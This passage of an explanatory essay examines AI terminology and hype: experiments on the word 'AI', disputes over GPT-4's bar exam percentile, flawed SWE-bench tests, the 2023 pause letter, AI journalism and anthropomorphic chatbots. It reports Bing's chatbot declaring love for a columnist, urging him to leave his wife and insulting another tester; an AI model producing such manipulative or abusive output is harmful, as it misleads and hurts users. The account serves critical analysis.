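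It is unclear how much of this depends on vocabulary. Bender cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four reasons why computers blur accountability: many people contribute to each system, software licences disclaim liability, bugs are accepted as normal, and people blame the computer. Only the last has much to do with what the computer is called. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers using faulty records from Horizon, an accounting system not sold as AI. Matzner argues that whoever runs a machine remains responsible for what it does, whether or not anyone supervises it. Courts and legislatures can enforce that rule whatever the machine is called, and without the rule, a more careful name would do little for the people affected.

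### Replacement words

Bender has suggested "automation" as an alternative to "AI", and a 2024 paper she co-wrote uses "probabilistic automation" in its title. The Italian politician Stefano Quintarelli proposed the deliberately silly SALAMI, for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences". In its guidelines, Georgetown tells staff to describe the specific technology instead of using a single substitute term, to admit what company or government secrecy prevents them from knowing, to name the companies involved, and to attribute actions to people instead of the technology.

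Consider an invented advertisement: "Our AI listens to your call-centre staff and identifies your top performers." The proposals would change it roughly as follows:

- **Automation:** "Our software automates the scoring of your call-centre staff."
- **Probabilistic automation:** "Our probabilistic automation scores your call-centre staff using patterns in past calls. Some scores will be wrong."
- **The specific system:** "Acme sells software that turns recorded calls into text and gives each employee a score. Acme built it using calls that supervisors had already rated. Acme has not published its error rate. Managers decide whether the scores affect anyone's pay."

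"Automation" removes the suggestion that something is listening, but it is even broader than "AI", since it also covers dishwashers. "Probabilistic automation" usefully warns of errors, but it covers systems as different as spam filters and chatbots. Only the last version identifies who built the system and who acts on its scores. It also gives a buyer reason to ask whether the supervisors' ratings were any good.

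The last version is several times as long as the advertisement, and a reporter may not be able to find out everything it contains. Tucker accepts that a full explanation will sometimes get in the way, and in those cases her staff point readers to other sources. She called the policy a practice to support "intellectual discipline", not an attempt to create new taboos.

### Experiments on the label

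The best evidence on whether "AI" misleads people more than other terms comes from *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022), which reports two online experiments with mostly British participants. In one, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot", and rated whatever it named. They received no other description, so any average difference between the groups beyond chance came from the term.

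The choice among the ten terms accounted for this much of the variation in people's ratings:

| Property rated | Variation explained by the term |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% |
| Tangibility | 36% |
| Competence | 18% |
| Human-like traits | 14% |
| Controllability | 14% |
| Complexity | 11% |

The familiarity result is unsurprising, since most people have used a computer and few have knowingly used a "sophisticated statistical model". More importantly, people attributed human-like traits to "artificial intelligence" more than to most of the other terms, which supports the complaint that the term implies a mind. They also rated it as more competent than an "algorithm", but about as competent as a "computer" or "computer program".

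These impressions did not carry over to specific tasks. The same participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a person at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. No term's ratings differed significantly from those for "artificial intelligence", and the largest gap was 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Ratings differed between tasks by as much as 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues suggest that asking for a comparison with humans may have made participants think of every system as "not a human".

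In the other experiment, 622 people read about a decision-maker called "artificial intelligence", one of five other technical terms, or "a manager". It either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated call-centre workers from the content and tone of their calls. Participants judged the decision fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two, and "robot", more. The effect depended on the task. Among the technical terms, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating workers and the worst for assigning maintenance. The experiment found no effect of terminology on answers to a longer questionnaire about the justice of the procedure.

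This result challenges critics who think the label makes people trust machines too much, because here "AI" lowered trust. Both experiments predate ChatGPT, though, and people's associations with the term may have changed since.

Later studies have not supported the prediction. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Druga et al., 2024), which Bender co-authored, reports a study in which 954 people read descriptions of fictitious products, worded either in human-like terms or without them. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. The type of product, combined with the kind of human-like language, seemed to matter more. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino et al., 2026) compared "algorithm" with "chatbot" in two preregistered studies, and participants consistently preferred "algorithm".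 This comparison doesn't test the term "AI", but it is another case in which the more fashionable term did worse.

The experiments test how individuals react to a few lines of text. Investors or government departments choosing what to fund might respond to the label differently, and Bender's argument about salespeople depends more on their reactions than on survey participants' trust in an imaginary product.

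### Reasons for keeping the term

Many fields keep names that no longer fit. Physicists still say "atom", from the Greek for "indivisible", even though atoms can be split. Critics can reply that companies sell products by calling them intelligent, while nobody uses the literal meaning of "atom" to sell anything. Grundmann thinks it is too late to banish "AI" from public use, and that specialists should instead define it in each talk or article. The Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, keeps the term but notes the debate over it and warns writers against attributing human characteristics to such systems.

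Legislators have another reason to want an umbrella term, since a law that listed specific products would soon be out of date. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its definition in 2023, and Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act follows it closely. Both definitions cover machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Neither requires the system to think or to match human abilities. The Act makes many of the distinctions that critics ask for by attaching most of its duties to particular uses, such as hiring, and setting separate rules for general-purpose models.

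However, a broad law doesn't have to use the word "AI". Langer and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation refers to "automated means" instead. That wording has an advantage when the concern is harm to people, because it includes software that only follows rules written by people. Such software can wrongly refuse someone a benefit as easily as a neural network can, but the AI Act is not meant to cover it.

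## 2023: Exam scores, "sparks of AGI" and the open letters

In the year after ChatGPT's release, AI companies made bigger claims for their models and supported many of these claims with scores from exams written for people. Critics asked what those scores measured and whether anyone outside the companies could check them. The best-known dispute was about the American bar exam, which most law graduates must pass before they can practise.

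### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In December 2022 the law professors Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) that GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, could not yet pass the exam's multiple-choice part. OpenAI released GPT-4 three months later. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the new model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, around the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th.

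Katz and Bommarito had also run this test, with the legal technology company Casetext. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) repeated the team's description of the result as "a watershed moment". Casetext had a commercial interest in the result because, as LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) pointed out, the company had just launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4.

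The score is easier to defend than the percentile. The body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's report cited no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the figure to a footnote in the team's draft paper that mentioned a chart "from a recent exam administration". Illinois used to publish such charts, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

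However, most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than people taking it for the first time. Martínez kept GPT-4's score at 298 and changed only the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
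| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The Illinois figures come from published charts. Martínez estimated the others by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, with a mean of 287.6 for first-time test-takers. On that curve about 31 of every 100 first-timers score below 270, the usual pass mark, and about 62 score below GPT-4. So GPT-4 beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (His abstract says 48%, but his results and this arithmetic give 45%.)

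The July or first-timer figure is the fairest for judging OpenAI's claim about "test takers". The last row is more relevant to headlines about GPT-4 beating lawyers but is easy to misread. It leaves out everyone who failed, so even a comfortable pass looks mediocre. People taking the exam also have little reason to aim much above the pass mark.

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th-percentile estimate and told Reuters it was conservative, because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set back law students' learning (Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023)). Neither reason addresses the large share of repeat takers in February.

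The essay score is also doubtful. Official graders follow a detailed rubric and train on sample essays until their marks agree. Katz and his colleagues instead compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose scores had not been published. They did not grade blind at first, though they later had other lawyers mark blinded samples. Martínez found the result suspicious because GPT-4 had done no better than GPT-3.5 on three other writing exams. On one, AP English Literature, GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

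But GPT-4 almost certainly passed. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and when Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, its accuracy was 75.6%, nearly the same as the original 75.7%. Accuracy rose to 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions and answers, so the original test somewhat understated what GPT-4 could do on that half of the exam. GPT-4 also improved on GPT-3.5. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers, so the rise was about 60 percentile points rather than the claimed 80.

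### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

That month, researchers at Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, published a 155-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete version of AGI. The puzzle about stacking eggs and a laptop came from their tests. According to a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, they also asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a letter in Gandhi's voice supporting an electron's campaign for US president.

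The researchers invented unusual tasks and showed what the model produced. A strange enough request is unlikely to have a ready-made answer in the training data, which gives this method an advantage over a standard exam. In one test, GPT-4 wrote a program that drew a unicorn. The researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to make the drawing a unicorn again. It succeeded, which required working out what was missing from that particular program.

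But hand-picked examples don't show how many failures the researchers left out. They acknowledged in the paper's introduction that their approach was subjective and informal. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, accused companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". The lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, and Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, said they chose the title partly because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

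Outsiders could not repeat the tests either, because Microsoft had used an early version of GPT-4, without the later training against hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. If a critic's attempt failed, nobody could tell whether the original example was a fluke or the model had changed. OpenAI found that the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams on average, which complicates Microsoft's explanation. But the later training could still have made the model worse at other tasks, such as drawing unicorns.

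Gary Marcus, writing in Communications of the ACM, called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He mainly objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training data, so outsiders could not tell whether its answers were new. He also asked whether a calculator might count as an early, incomplete AGI. That comparison underrates GPT-4, which could handle mathematics, law and programming in one system, but he was right that the claim had no clear test, because the Microsoft researchers did not say which failings would rule a system out as an early AGI.

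Futurism reported that a Google executive had said the company's chatbot Bard learned to translate Bengali without the necessary training, and that a team at Stanford had dismissed such apparent signs of AGI as an illusion. Much of the team's argument concerned how tests are scored. If a test asks for a five-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will pass about 3% of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will pass about 59%. Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden leap. This is a good reason to doubt that abilities appear suddenly, but the better model can still do the sums more often.

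### What a test score measures

Even an accurate score may not measure what the test's name suggests. One reason is contamination, when a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data. OpenAI found a minority of the exam questions in GPT-4's training data. It scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower result. It found none of the bar exam questions, and Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) relied on that check in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. But as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes, nobody else can verify the check, because OpenAI kept the training data secret.

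Another difficulty is that exam writers design their questions for people. Law students who write good exam answers have usually learned other things that lawyers need, so examiners don't have to test everything. The same may not be true of a language model, which can have an unusual mixture of abilities. GPT-4's scores on two mathematics contests would be very strange for a student. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, which is for students up to tenth grade, and 60 on the harder AMC 12. Random guessing would earn an average of 30 on the AMC 10.

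The bar exam is an imperfect measure even for people, because it tests general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions don't resemble the work of practising lawyers. Martínez adds that people take it without books, while GPT-4 had been trained on so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam.

*Line Goes Up?* (2025) goes further and argues that benchmark scores are not a reliable sign of general cognitive ability, partly because models can fail when researchers alter the questions to trip them up. This is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from an exam, but it doesn't make the score meaningless. The same caution applies to failures, because a model that fails a question with one prompt may succeed with another, as the bar exam results show.

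### Flawed tests of programming

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, looks closer to real work. Each problem gives a model an issue reported in an open-source Python project and the code as it stood before the fix. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

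By early 2026 the best score had risen to 80.9%, but progress had slowed. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models themselves, OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws.

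Many of these flaws made models look worse than they were. For one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a differently named function would fail. Another description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three, so models often fixed the bug described and still failed. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%.

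Contamination instead raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes that helped it guess what the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix down to the line numbers when given only the problem's identification number. The two kinds of error don't reliably cancel out, because a model that has seen more of the answers can pass more of the unfair tests.

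OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some had unfairly strict tests or left out requirements, while others had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. A model that solved only the sound tasks would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed some broken ones. Its score could therefore be too high or too low.

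These audits support the critics' complaint that companies advertise scores without knowing enough about the tests. They are much weaker evidence that the models can't program, since OpenAI found that many solutions marked as failures were correct.

### The pause letter and the reply

Claims about GPT-4's abilities also shaped the argument over what governments and companies should do. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), based on the premise that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. The signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others could verify. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that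 they were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale.

More than 1,100 people signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI training early on, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Fortune (2023). The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also signed. They worried about false information, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace people, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023).

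The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in support. Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major rejected the letter within days in DAIR (2023), a statement published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. They called the letter's premises hype because it treated "powerful digital minds" as something companies were close to building. They argued that such language leads people to trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to the software. They said it also distracts from present harms, such as worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

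They asked for regulation instead of a pause. They wanted companies to have to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted people affected by these systems, such as artists, gig workers and migrants, to have a say in the rules. The two sides agreed on some points, including the need for watermarks on synthetic media and the danger of leaving such decisions to unelected technology executives. Mitchell separately told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*), which was a serious practical problem for a pause.

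The reply was right that nothing in GPT-4's exam results showed a mind. But it treated "human-competitive intelligence" as equally imaginary, although GPT-4 had already competed with people on the bar exam, even by Martínez's figures. A system can be dangerous without having a mind, so rejecting the letter's language does not settle whether its warning was sound. Marcus, for example, thought GPT-4 had little to do with AGI, yet wrote that without transparency people "must contemplate shutting these projects down".

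In May more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement contained no claims about minds or existing models' abilities, so the objection to the March letter's description of AI did not apply to it. Critics could still call it a distraction, or marketing by the companies whose leaders had signed.

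## From 2022: News coverage and pictures of AI

Most people heard about AI through news reports, not technical papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, set out the case against those reports two months before ChatGPT came out. They had read more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and they sorted the recurring faults into four groups:

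- Four pitfalls concern comparisons with people: writing as though a tool acts on its own, illustrating software with robots, likening its workings to human intelligence, and matching its skill against a person's on a narrow task.
- Six concern exaggeration: hyperbole, analogies with events like the industrial revolution, unsupported forecasts, false claims about a tool, false claims about a study, and grand words for mundane operations.
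- Two concern sources: treating company spokespeople and developers as neutral, and reusing publicity wording.
- Six concern limits: leaving them out, burying them, attributing them to "skeptics", ignoring the human work behind a tool, quoting accuracy figures without caveats, and calling a system an inscrutable black box.

### The checklist applied to one article

In December 2019 the New York Times ran a 1,500-word feature on Bakpax, a program that marked schoolwork. In *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the post that introduced the checklist, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 19 problems in the feature. It claimed that AI was "starting to take over repetitive tasks in classrooms, like grading", and that the auto-grader "teaches itself how to score". In fact the program compared students' answers with correct answers that people had entered. The reporter took phrases such as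 "read students' handwriting" from the company's publicity. The feature also cited a study as evidence that machine-learning systems could teach better than human tutors, but the study never mentions machine learning. The reporter raised privacy concerns only in passing and followed them with reassurance from the developer.

Bakpax shut down in May 2022, which Kapoor and Narayanan call "hardly a surprise". But start-ups close for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence of whether the program marked work correctly. The errors about the grader and the study are much better evidence against the article, because the reporter could have caught both by asking how the program worked and checking the paper.

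The checklist doesn't measure how common these faults were, because Kapoor and Narayanan picked the examples and did not publish a rate for each pitfall. Some of its advice is also dated. They objected to comparing AI with human skills because AI tools "only work in a narrow range of settings", which was true of diagnostic software in 2019 but is much less true of current chatbots. Their examples of unjustified forecasts include a 2021 prediction in the New York Times that clumsy chatbots would eventually become "truly conversational". They may have been right that the article gave no evidence, but the forecast turned out to be more accurate than most scepticism about it.

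### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a small group of testers a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) described two personas, a helpful if erratic librarian and "Sydney", which seemed to him like "a moody, manic-depressive teenager". Sydney's messages declared love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose ended the article with a foreboding "that A.I. had crossed a threshold". A podcast host at The Ringer (2023) introduced an interview with Roose by calling the technology "almost like the discovery of an alien intelligence".

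Roose acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot, that most people would use it for simpler things, that it was not sentient, and that it could not carry out any of the destructive acts it described.

The full transcript, which the newspaper also published, makes the most dramatic passage less striking. Roose asked the chatbot whether there were any rules it wished it could change, and it answered no. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people repress, and asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot began its reply with a disclaimer that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment" before it said "I want to be alive". Roose explained in his column that these were the thoughts the chatbot would have if it had a shadow self, but the headline above the transcript quoted only "I Want to Be Alive".

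On a podcast from The New Republic, the co-host Laura Marsh objected that both the hype and the warnings sounded "straight out of science fiction", and that familiar stories about superintelligent machines colour every chat with Bing. Roose had considered a similar explanation, that the model might be drawing on novels in which an AI seduces a human. (Marsh's co-host had just introduced the conversation as one with ChatGPT, which was a different product.)

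Several of the eighteen pitfalls apply to the column. Roose wrote of what Sydney "wanted", and suggested that nobody may ever know exactly why such models respond as they do. He also quoted, without challenge, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who said such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yet Roose had found them in one evening by typing, which Microsoft's own staff could have done. But the checklist was mainly meant to guard against flattering coverage, and this column told readers that the product was not ready for release.

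Roose was right about that. His prompts explain the shadow-self passage, but they don't explain the declarations of love, which continued after he tried to change the subject and asked for help buying a rake. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* reports that the chatbot insulted another tester, a reporter named O'Brien, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Scott told Roose that the length and range of Roose's conversation might have contributed to the chatbot's behavior, and that Microsoft might try limiting chats. Microsoft had announced changes by 18 February, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT's Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes* (2023), and it capped conversations at five exchanges. The coverage was good evidence that the chatbot behaved badly in long conversations,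 but not that it had desires.

### Robots, brains and the colour blue

Kapoor complained in an interview with Princeton Engineering about news articles that illustrate "glorified Excel spreadsheets" with pictures of the Terminator. His checklist includes a CNN story that used a picture of a robot to illustrate software that finds patterns in financial data.

Better Images of AI, a project that began in 2021, collects and commissions alternatives in a free library. Its team held four roundtables and four workshops in 2022, with more than 100 people from technology, media, education, research, policy and the arts. Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*, turned the results into a guide. They argue that the usual motifs mislead in different ways:

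- Humanoid robots suggest that software acts of its own free will, which hides the people who made it. White robots also associate intelligence with being white.
- Glowing brains suggest that machines can do, or soon will do, anything a human brain can.
- Blue backgrounds evoke progress, but also seem male, clinical and distant, and nudge viewers towards resignation.
- A robot hand reaching for a human one, after Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, makes AI look godlike and its developers divine.

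They also advise against descending code, science fiction references and white men in suits. These pictures leave out most of the people involved, including the workers who label data and mine rare earths. At one roundtable, a researcher from Nigeria described trying to imagine a cover for a report on African women in AI and failing to think of anything "beyond brains and neurons and blue".

Under the guide's four tests, a picture should show only what the system can do, show people working with it, depict the specific technology, and depict AI only if the story needs it. The last test is the most useful because software has no appearance to photograph. A story about AI in agriculture, for example, can show a farm.

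Dihal and Duarte make a good case that the pictures are inaccurate, but a weaker one that these pictures cause the public's misunderstandings. They cite research showing that non-experts often equate AI with robots or androids from films. Films could have produced that belief without stock photographs, and asking experts what an image conveys doesn't measure how it affects readers.

### Measuring the coverage

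In a content analysis, researchers code a sample of articles by fixed rules instead of picking examples by hand. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, provide a baseline from the year before ChatGPT. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compare North America with China, India and the Middle East. (Andrew Piper is a literary scholar, not the journalist Kelsey Piper.) Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) and *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint about headlines, both include coverage from 2025.

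| Study | Sample | Coding of tone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in three US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | Three trained graduate students | 46% mainly benefits, 37% mainly costs |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 articles about AI in 12 outlets, January 2022 to September 2024 | Two language models | Negative: 33% in North America, 13–15% elsewhere |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines, August 2024 to July 2025 | Sentiment analysis | 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative |
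| Constructive Institute | 498 Danish articles on AI in companies, 2025 | By hand | 47% positive, 32% neutral |

The studies differ too much to show a trend. A headline contains less opinion than a whole article, and stories about companies adopting AI will include more successes than stories about AI and elections. Most of these samples also cover AI in general, not only generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code).

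Piper and Pearman's comparison is the most informative because they also coded 4,000 articles from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI. In North America, 41% of those articles were negative, compared with 33% of the AI articles. North American reporters wrote about AI more negatively than reporters elsewhere, but less negatively than about other topics. The AI stories there still included cautionary lessons more often, by 15 percentage points, though the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers accounted for tone. They gave both language models the same articles, and the models' results agreed only moderately on which moral keywords were most common, so the broad differences are more reliable than the exact figures.

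Vicsek and colleagues found little hype before ChatGPT. Most articles contained neither grandiose language nor language about AI falling short of its promises, and the second was more common than the first. Narayanan has complained, in the Princeton Engineering interview, that the news covers exotic risks while ignoring everyday harms. His complaint may fit later coverage better than this sample, in which about a quarter of articles raised bias or inequality, a fifth raised surveillance or privacy, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

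### Who gets quoted

The evidence that reporters depend on industry is stronger. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets in 2018 and found that companies were already the largest group of sources. Hanna Barakat studied New York Times coverage from January to March 2024 for a project described in Tech Policy Press, and concluded that the paper's reporters consistently overlooked the views of people outside the commercial technology industry. Three quarters of the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample cited at least one person from a company.

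Tone also varied with the choice of sources. When everyone cited had a stake in the product, 71% of articles focused mainly on benefits, compared with 12% when none of the people cited had a stake. University researchers describing their own systems counted as having a stake, which is sensible, since they too want attention and funding.

This doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company and probably have something good to report, while a reporter investigating a failure may start elsewhere. Reporters can also disagree with the people they quote. Among New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% still emphasized drawbacks, mostly because the journalists added their own criticism. The figure at the Wall Street Journal was 7%.

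### What reaches readers

These studies all examine articles rather than their effects on readers. Vicsek and colleagues warn that audiences rarely adopt a news frame completely, and that its effect depends on their education, experience and values. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which following AI news could be associated with both more trust in AI and more fear of it. People who already care about AI may read more about it, so such a link doesn't show that the news changed their minds. Experiments on human-like wording test effects on readers more directly, but most use product descriptions or chatbots instead of news stories.

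### Guidance for newsrooms

The Associated Press, whose stylebook already warned against giving AI human characteristics, told its journalists in August 2023 to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as unvetted source material. The second rule is about using AI rather than covering it, and many newsrooms have no rules on either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 200 articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written and found that only 12 of the newspapers had a public policy on AI use.

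Advice on coverage has spread mostly through universities. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit* includes the eighteen pitfalls, and Wageningen University & Research recommends the Better Images guide to its staff in *How to depict artificial intelligence?*.

It is unclear whether any of this changed what newspapers print, because the content analyses don't compare outlets before and after they adopted guidance. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It examined 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024. Of the 1,631 that were mainly about LLMs, 45.5% presented the technology as an agent that does things, and 8.8% credited it with something like thought. Language suggesting thought varied by outlet but not by region, and was more common than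 expected in the New York Times, the Straits Times and Agence France-Presse. That suggests house style matters, so guidance could in principle work.

Nguyen and Wischnewski found no articles that attributed feelings to LLMs, which is surprising given the coverage of Bing's chatbot. Perhaps their search missed stories that called the chatbot Bing or Sydney. They also point out that describing chatbots in human terms isn't always hype, since a journalist who calls chatbots "bullshitters" is criticizing them.

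### Dismissive claims

Kelsey Piper makes the opposite complaint, that prestigious outlets print, without checking it, the claim that chatbots merely predict the next word. None of the eighteen pitfalls covers this, so a reporter could follow the whole checklist and still tell readers that a system can't do something it routinely does.

The claim does appear in coverage that is otherwise alarmed or impressed. Roose lost sleep over Sydney, but he told readers that such models are "simply guessing at which answers might be most appropriate". On The New Republic's podcast, the Washington Post reporter Will Oremus described ChatGPT as "essentially figuring out which words tend to go together", and the hosts did not challenge this. Both descriptions leave out the training on human ratings that turned a text predictor into a chatbot.

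The content analyses suggest that outright dismissal is uncommon. In Nguyen and Wischnewski's sample, only 6.19% of the sentences with an LLM as their subject denied that it had agency, and many of those denials may have been correct. Vicsek and colleagues found that 53% of articles mentioned AI's shortcomings and 57% mentioned that it worked well, with some doing both. Industry voices also appear far more often than critics in the news pages, so these counts support the checklist's main worry better than Piper's.

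But her complaint is about accuracy, and none of these studies checked whether the articles were true. A coder can mark a sentence about AI's limits as negative without checking whether the system has those limits. The samples also come mainly from newspapers and news agencies, so they would miss a dismissive essay in a magazine.

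## From 2023: Chatbots described and designed as if they were people

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's conversational language model, LaMDA, was sentient. He had been testing whether it produced hate speech, and he published an edited interview with it. When he suggested that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, the output was "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and fired him in July. The company said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his claims and that the evidence did not support them.

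The transcript is poor evidence of sentience. Lemoine's question assumed the answer, much as Roose's request for a "shadow self" did with Bing's chatbot eight months later. LaMDA's output also described enjoying time with friends and family, which it did not have. When the Post's reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, the reply was no. Lemoine explained that she had treated it like a robot, so it had responded like one. But if the chatbot's answers about itself depended on who was asking, neither answer was good evidence of whether it had feelings.

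Lemoine knew far more about such software than Weizenbaum's secretary knew about ELIZA, so if he overestimated LaMDA, his expertise did not prevent it. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote in the Post that they had warned Google this would happen. The ELIZA effect explains the mistake as a result of how people read, but critics also blame the writers who describe chatbots in human terms and the companies that design them to seem human.

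### Description and design

Inie, Druga and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphizing a chatbot by description, as when a journalist writes that it "thinks", from doing so by design, as when a company has it output "I feel". A newspaper can change its own wording, but only the developer can change what the chatbot produces.

The researchers proposed four categories of human-like language used to describe systems: cognition, agency, biology and communication. Bender and Inie later added words that present software as a collaborator. In *Mirages* (2023), Abercrombie and colleagues distinguished design cues in a system's voice, in the content of its output, and in its style and register. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues divided the content cues further. The table combines these lists and adds interface features.

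| Where the cue appears | Kind of cue | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Cognition | "understands", "reasoning", "ignores" |
| Description | Agency | "ChatGPT helps the students" |
| Description | Collaboration | "co-write", "co-create" |
| Description | Communication | "asked", "told", "lied" |
| Description | Biology | "neurons", "synapses" |
| Design | Voice | Intonation, hesitations |
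| Design | Claims to be a person | "I", "me" |
| Design | Claims to have a body | Advice based on its own breathing exercises |
| Design | Claims to have inner states | "I feel", "I'm not sure" |
| Design | Relationship-building | Empathy, agreeing with the user's feelings |
| Design | Interface | A name, a face, typing dots, emojis |

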